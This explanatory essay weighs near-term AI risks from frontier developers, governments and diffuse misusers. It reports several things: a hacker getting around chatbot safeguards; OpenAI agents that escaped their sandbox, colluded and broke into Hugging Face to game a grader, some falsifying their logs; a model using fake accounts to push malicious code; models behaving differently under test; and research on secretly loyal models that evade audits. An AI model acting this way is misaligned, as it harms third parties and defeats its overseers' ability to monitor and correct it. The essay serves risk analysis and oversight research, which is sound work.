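# Whether the largest near-term AI risks come from frontier developers and governments

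## Who could do harm with AI, and what is in dispute?

General-purpose AI models can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs mostly did one specialised job. A handful of organisations build the most capable models, and anyone with an internet connection can use some version of them. Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about where the worst harm of the next few years will come from. Some expect it to come from the companies that build the models, or from governments that might command or copy those companies. Others expect it to come from the far larger number of people who can get hold of a finished model, a few of whom are criminals or terrorists.

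Developers train such a model with software that passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through layers of simple connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that these strengths are the model's weights. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it, so much of the argument is about who gets a copy.

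A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers have had to base their definitions on something they can measure, and California's legislature chose computing power. Under the state's SB 53 (2025), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The legislators evidently expected these numbers to become outdated, since they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

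### Why so few organisations can train one

Chips are the main obstacle. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million of these, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, and Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

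Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is surprisingly low beside these sums. Part of the gap is the cost of finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor who can see what worked may avoid much of that spending. By Epoch AI's reading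 of its accounts, the Chinese developer Z.ai had total expenses of $312 million in the first half of 2025. By October 2026 it had the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, about six or seven months behind the best closed models. So only a small group of developers leads, but a company can follow closely behind for much less money.

Few researchers know how to run this kind of project, and companies pay a lot to hire them away from each other. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes Meta spending heavily on star recruits, several of whom soon left. Some researchers worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

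### Who controls a model after release

A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and customers reach it through a service the developer can monitor, change or shut off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why a closed model is easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but the copies already on other people's machines would still work.

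People who download a model can also switch off any filter that comes with it, and they can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard. Nobody else sees how downloaders then use the model.

Control over a closed model is far from perfect, since users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. That control also belongs to the company that runs the model. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), compares users of open weights to free yeomen and users of corporate services to serfs, because the latter use the models on someone else's terms. Open weights also let researchers outside the companies take a model apart and test it.

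### Five routes to harm

It helps to sort the dangers by who acts.

1. A developer's model does something its developer never intended. Misalignment is the general name for a model pursuing something other than what its developers or users want. Loss of control is the severe case, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot promptly stop them.
2. Company leaders or officials deliberately use AI to take power that isn't theirs. The extreme version is an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters.
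3. A state uses AI against its own people or its rivals, through surveillance, propaganda, weapons or hacking. No coup is necessary, and the use may be entirely legal in that state.
4. Criminals, individuals or small groups misuse a closed service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include fraud, cyber operations and biological misuse. (States use these services too, in which case the harm belongs with the states.)
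5. The same kinds of people download weights and run the model themselves. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

The last two routes together make up diffuse misuse. The others involve large actors, and these are what people mean when they say the main danger comes from frontier developers and governments. In practice, the routes may combine. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, guesses in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that if things go very badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several smaller failures feeding each other. In his example, a terrorist attack using AI frightens the American government into keeping the best models for itself, and a secret arms race with China follows.

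Even a single event can be hard to attribute. Between December 2025 and January 2026, an unidentified hacker stole 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data from Mexican government agencies. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, the hacker got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude, and at times used ChatGPT, to find weaknesses and write attack scripts. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* credits ChatGPT with thousands of reports on what to attack next. But OpenAI said in The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) that its tools had refused the hacker's requests. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the press coverage doesn't settle which company's model the hacker relied on.

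The hacker also needed security flaws to exploit, and Gambit Security, the firm that investigated, counted at least 20 across the tax authority, the electoral institute and other public bodies. If the agencies had fixed them, the choice of chatbot would probably have mattered much less. The agencies' IT departments may have been better placed to prevent the theft than the one or two American companies that made the tool.

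The Mexican theft can be cited as evidence of risk from frontier developers or from diffuse misuse. Classifying cases by the tool's origin would attribute most misuse by small actors to large developers, because most of the tools these actors use trace back to a large developer's training run. Classifying by who carried out the act is more informative. The theft then counts as diffuse misuse, with the developer's weak safeguards and the victim's weak security as contributing causes. Open weights and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, make a tool's origin even harder to trace. With open weights, one company may train a model, someone in another country may fine-tune it, and a third party may pass it on.

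### The two positions

People who see frontier developers and governments as the largest near-term risk argue that the strongest models exist inside a few organisations before anyone else has them. The people in charge there already have money and computing power, and those who run a state also have police and soldiers. If a model misbehaves badly there, or an ambitious person decides to use it, outsiders may be unable to undo the result. Small actors, in their view, have weaker models and less hardware, and the rest of society can usually see what they have done and respond.

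In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries substantially more about large actors seizing power than about small ones causing destruction, and he includes AI companies among the actors that might seize it. Barak is particularly concerned about power passing to a few people. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, worries most about AI systems themselves taking over, as he explains in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). The members of this camp rank the risks similarly but disagree about much else. Barak, for example, thinks a takeover by scheming AI is fairly unlikely on present evidence, because current models tend to fail in ways connected with the task they were given, and he sees little sign of them covertly pursuing some other goal. In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) found overwhelming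 concern about the power of the frontier labs at a meeting of researchers, executives and academics in San Francisco, but the event was called Open Frontier, so its attendees were not a random sample.

The argument that small actors pose the largest risk rests on their number. Amodei makes this argument very well, even though he does not think they pose the largest risk. Mass killing takes both desire and skill, and one person rarely has both. People able to release a plague have probably spent years training as biologists and have careers to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the patience and knowledge. A sufficiently capable model could give anyone the knowledge, and only one of its millions of users would need to have the desire. If the model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it after the first attack.

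Bill Joy, the computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, made a similar argument in 2000 in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He expected new technologies to spread destructive power well beyond nation-states, to extreme individuals. Present-day advocates of this view are hard to name. When Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter in favour of open weights in July 2026, Alexander looked for the leaders of the other side. He found nobody who admitted to being one, only some officials in the Trump administration whose main concern was China. The fear is more visible in company policy. For example, Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

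Much of the disagreement is about whether there would be warning before a major disaster. Alexander expects criminals with open-weight models to cause a smaller disaster before a huge one, and governments to overreact to it, whereas he expects a superintelligent AI planning a takeover to stay quiet until it was ready. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a very large one. The answer matters in practice because, as Barak points out, restricting access guards against misuse but also tends to concentrate power.

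### What "largest" and "near-term" mean

People who disagree about which risk is largest often measure different things. One measure is harm that has already happened. Small actors have a long record of thefts, frauds and abuse images, but states have a record too, and Amodei cites China's use of AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. A simple count of cases would be misleading, because companies can publish what they catch their customers doing, as Anthropic does (with a warning that its cases are not typical), while few governments publish their own abuses.

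Another measure is expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. Greenblatt estimates that releasing the weights of models good enough to help amateurs make bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year, though he calls this figure quite uncertain. He reasons that COVID killed about 30 million people and that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A tenth of a percent of 30 million is only 30,000, so his total depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1% and on the possibility of something worse than COVID.

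Yet Greenblatt does not regard this as the largest risk. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes together to kill perhaps 20% of people. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, compared with half a million from five years of the open-weight scenario. Even if the first figure were a thousand times too high, it would still be larger than the second. Both figures are one man's judgement, and he gives no date for the takeover.

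Comparing worst cases does little to settle who poses the larger risk, because each side can point to a scenario that ends in extinction. For frontier developers and governments, that scenario is takeover. For small actors, Amodei mentions mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them or fight them off, and a powerful enough model might help someone create them.

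The last harm is an irreversible loss of liberty, which may kill no one. Barak would consider rule by a small unelected group a bad future even if everyone were well off. Legal definitions can miss this harm. A bloodless coup would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

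"Near-term" here means roughly the next five years, to the end of 2031. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away, so the window is long enough to test his worry. Barak looks five to ten years ahead, so the later part of his range falls outside the window. A harm counts in full if it starts within the window. For example, a dictatorship that AI helped to install in 2030 would count in full, however long it lasted.

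## Can frontier developers cause harm by accident?

A developer can cause harm with a model that no outsider has ever used. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The damage was modest, but OpenAI and outside investigators have documented the incident in unusual detail, so it is a good case for judging how much harm accidents at frontier developers could do.

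### Why the developer is exposed first

A developer has each of its models before anyone else does, and it never releases some of them. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By July, Anthropic's most capable model, slightly ahead of Mythos 5, was one it called "Model 2" and used only internally, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

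Developers also test their models without the safeguards that customers get, because testers can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that this is normal and that the industry has done it for years. Without safeguards, a model may be at its most dangerous while it is still inside the company.

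Internal deployment is when a developer uses a model inside its own organisation, often before or without public release. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, and a model that writes a company's code needs access to its systems. On July 20, OpenAI said that internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods had revealed failures that pre-release tests missed. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI suspended access, built a new monitoring system and replayed some of the earlier failures. The new system caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones it still missed to be minor.

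Outsiders see all this late, and usually by invitation. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had agreed to take part. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR published the study as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

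### How competition rewards speed

Careful testing takes time and computing power. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skips this can use that computing power to improve its models. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slowed down alone would lose ground. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made the same point in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

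Anthropic's record shows the effect of competitive pressure. The company had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew that promise in February 2026 on the grounds that its rivals would not stop. In June it became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. The two positions are fairly consistent, since a company that thinks pausing alone is useless has good reason to want everyone to pause.

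The American government has shown little interest in imposing a slowdown. In September Donald Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). That week, however, he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers.

Developers can be cautious despite competition. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in 2026, though the company itself chose when to stop and when to start again. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the first pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

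### The Hugging Face incident

The trouble began in May, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program rewards a model for completing tasks. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because they required online files that the agents couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent left a note in a shared internal service on May 12, asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

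OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to halt the test. On July 4 the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. Security staff then discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the service, so they shut it down and fixed the flaws they had found. The leaders of the response still didn't realise that agents were communicating with each other, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.

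The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of them. These made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. On July 8, agents stuck on such exercises set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the board by July 13, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on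 the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking filters turned off for these agents.

Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they got those answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

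Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, contained it partly with the help of an open-weight model, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI began a proper investigation only on July 19, when an alert in its network prompted one. By then agents had gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On July 21, thirteen days after the agents got back online, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

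OpenAI shut down the test, secured the research model's weights and stopped all training and use of the model by July 25. The company now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff must pause the training or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

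### Who was at fault

Most of the blame belongs to OpenAI. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that letting the agents get so far was "probably slightly reckless", and Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the company had not contained or monitored them well. Both spoke before OpenAI published its full report in August. The missed warnings described in that report make the company look worse.

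In its defence, OpenAI says it had good safeguards but did not apply them to this test. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because, while investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Even if the claim is right, OpenAI is in effect admitting that it could have prevented the break-in with tools it mostly had.

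Hugging Face and the maker of the shared service also had flaws in their software, as did the Mexican agencies whose data was stolen. But a person chose to commit the theft in Mexico, while the OpenAI incident was clearly a developer's accident because it involved no criminal customer or anonymous downloader.

People disagree about whether the agents went "rogue". Woodward says no, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says yes, in the sense that they went far beyond what anyone intended, though without malicious goals of their own. Hobbhahn's description fits the evidence better. The instructions limited agents to one specified flaw in each exercise, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the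 attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined it anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

The harm was limited. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products, and Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or software. But OpenAI also says the agents copied private files that Hugging Face was storing for its users, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and placed some private data in public datasets. Much of this was material for other AI tests. The agents also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's technical report describes a break-in to an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, and Modal says its own platform was unharmed, although Axios wrote that the agents had hacked Modal itself.

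All this is far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that California's law treats as catastrophic. Hobbhahn thinks OpenAI was lucky that the agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people. The target did depend on what the task happened to be, since the agents went wherever they expected to find information about the test.

Like OpenAI, Meta lost control of a test. In August it disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the model's internet access incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

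### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and an unreleased model called Astra as the reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that on August 7 the company had decided Astra might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which its safety policy had committed it to pause development.

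It isn't clear how much each reason mattered. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", while its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also said that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But another model from Astra's family took over OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19, so the two reasons were not entirely separate.

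The second pause followed another escape. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a chatbot service on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In its safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

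OpenAI's incident report gives the September 20 escape as the reason for this pause, but the Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The government incidents do not appear to have exposed any private information.

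TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. The pause ended on October 1. Condon reported that OpenAI had said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

The pauses count in OpenAI's favour, since both were expensive and no law seems to have required them. Yet the September escape came a month after the company announced stricter isolation for this kind of work. Keeping capable agents off the internet is evidently hard, even for a company with a recent and very public reason to try.

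### METR's review of Anthropic

If a model can escape containment, the risk depends heavily on what it would do afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

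Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of Anthropic's report, had no wider access to the company, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models as of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than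 the published evidence suggested.

METR's conclusion about July is reassuring, but we can infer little from it about 2028 unless we know how quickly the models are improving. A model that is safe because it is weak will not stay safe as it becomes more capable, though one that is safe because it is well aligned may.

### How fast internal models are improving

AI development might speed up if models take over the research that produces their successors. The gap between the systems a developer has and those outsiders know about could then widen quickly.

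METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect with much greater access to the company. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of automated research.

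In the cases outsiders know about, the internal models were not far ahead of the public ones. Model 2 was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5. OpenAI's research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and ran it without the usual safeguards. The training and the missing safeguards together probably mattered more in July than any large lead in raw ability. An internal model can therefore be more dangerous than the public ones without being years ahead of them.

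### Is the misalignment bounded?

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak bases his doubts about an AI takeover on what he calls "bounded misalignment". He thinks current models may break obvious rules to finish a job, but don't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. Barak published this on July 13, the day OpenAI's agents were finishing their attack on Hugging Face and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

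If Barak is right, developers can use one AI model to monitor another for bad behaviour. Either model might make mistakes, but neither has a hidden goal that would lead it to protect the other, so adding monitors catches more failures. The monitor can even be the stronger of the two models. If the models shared a hidden goal, extra monitors would be useless because they would share it too.

The Hugging Face incident supports Barak's view about motive. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and even their strangest behaviour stemmed from that goal. Many researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, not people.

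The evidence on collusion is less favourable to Barak. Agents working on different exercises pooled their discoveries and took orders from each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". This behaviour doesn't refute Barak's claim, because the agents were not monitors and were all trying to beat the same test. But it does show that copies of a model can start working together against their instructions without anyone planning it. In Barak's favour, when OpenAI later ran its AI reviewer on some of the records, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

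The investigators faced a version of this problem. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

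Developers can miss even easily detected failures if nobody is looking for them. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the July test, and its staff did not act on the warnings they had. The company has responded with better isolation, monitoring and training. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic". The prosaic explanation seems largely right for July insofar as ordinary security work could have prevented the break-in, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as wrong.

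Bounded misalignment can also do great harm, as Barak accepts. An agent that will break into a company to pass a test might do much worse with control of a power grid or a weapons system. Barak's own example of a high-stakes use is AI that helps build its successors. He expects misalignment there to grow or shrink over time rather than stay level. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but admits they have not yet shown that they can.

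It is getting harder to tell from tests whether newer models are safer. During an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the tests and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models detecting that they were being tested. If the models did detect this, their good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

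## Could company leaders or officials use AI to seize power?

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents did things nobody at the company had asked for. A perfectly obedient model could also be dangerous if the person giving it orders wanted to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue this in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry mainly about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers, and think even established democracies are at risk.

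Their argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and weapons design. In April 2025 they wrote that AI would have to become far more capable before it added much to the risk of a coup. Models have since become much better at hacking and can now out-argue champion debaters. It is much less clear whether models could plan a seizure of power, and they can't yet replace an army.

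### Why coups have needed many people

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson describes two main kinds of coup in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use their troops to take power suddenly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

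Military coups and power grabs by sitting leaders both need a lot of help. A general needs soldiers, and a president who wants to jail his opponents needs police, prosecutors and judges who will go along with it. Whoever takes power then needs people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back.

The number of active supporters can still be surprisingly small. Davidson relies here on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a military coup don't want to fight one another, so most join whichever side they think will win. The plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that they have already won, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Some plotters gather the senior officers in a room, tell them that everyone has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone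 objects.

Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, because those soldiers would not know how many of their colleagues agreed with them. This would be very hard with human soldiers in the United States, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. With machines, the plotter might need to control only a tenth of them, provided the rest did nothing.

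### Three ways AI could replace the helpers

The simplest way would be to use an AI workforce that obeys one leader. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since plenty of people will want AI in government and the military to follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and a president can point out that soldiers already answer to the commander-in-chief. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Existing military AI avoids this problem because it follows instructions and its human operators judge what is legal. Davidson thinks current American law might allow a robot army that obeys only the president, though he considers this contrary to the Constitution's intent.

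A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. The head of an AI company is probably best placed to plant one, although an official, an employee or a foreign spy might manage it. The model would behave normally with customers and testers. If the company used it to build the next model, the first model could pass the loyalty on, and after several generations the loyalty might reach systems that the company sells to the military. Human engineers would have a good chance of noticing something odd along the way, but there might be few of them involved if AI did most of the engineering.

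The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. That assumption is very uncertain, but even a much smaller workforce would help someone trying to outmanoeuvre a legislature. Chief executives might demand unmonitored access by arguing that it made them more productive, and heads of state could cite national security.

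These dangers reinforce each other. A chief executive whose company's internal models openly obey him could order them to plant secret loyalties in the models the company sells. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI could ask it for advice on getting obedient AI systems into the army.

### How one project could pull ahead

Nobody has exclusive access to decisive AI if a rival's model is nearly as good, and at present the rivals are close. Automated AI research might change this. If a company's model became good enough to do the company's research, the company could run many copies of it day and night, and each improvement they found would help them find the next one sooner. A rival that reached the same stage six months later would then be far behind. If the leader's research were running ten times as fast as before, for example, it would have made five years of progress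 at the old pace in those six months. The leader could also use its advantage to buy more chips, sabotage its competitors or lobby for limits on them.

The feedback could be weaker than this, because research requires experiments that run on chips, and a company can't build a new chip factory in a month. Outsiders can't tell how far the process has gone, since Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's October assessment, but the internal models they know about were only a little ahead of the public ones.

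Forethought is at least as worried about access narrowing inside a company. Today many employees use the best models in their work, so they know what the models can do. If AI replaced most of the researchers, only a few executives might know. A secretly loyal model could also do badly on purpose in outside tests, so everyone else would underestimate it.

### Can a model hide a loyalty?

Researchers have built a crude version of a secretly loyal AI. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight model, to favour a particular politician. The models behaved normally with almost all users, but if a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models were meant to encourage that user to commit violence, sabotage or similar acts.

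All three models did this in about 70% of the test conversations where they were meant to. They did it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without such a user, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain. The loyalty was fairly reliable and very selective, and making the model larger had almost no effect on its reliability or selectivity.

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty by talking to the models, without examining their internals. The standard questioning techniques they tried found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician was involved, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger the loyal behavior. When the auditors knew the name, the most successful technique worked 17% of the time on one of the models, and most did worse. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also struggled to tell the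 altered models from ordinary ones.

Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model rated samples of the data for anything worrying, and it picked out planted examples even when they were a small part of it, though less precisely as their share fell. This helps a company that wants to catch a rogue employee, but it doesn't help an outside auditor much if the culprit is the chief executive, who can decide what the auditor sees. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to have access to the training data and the model's internals.

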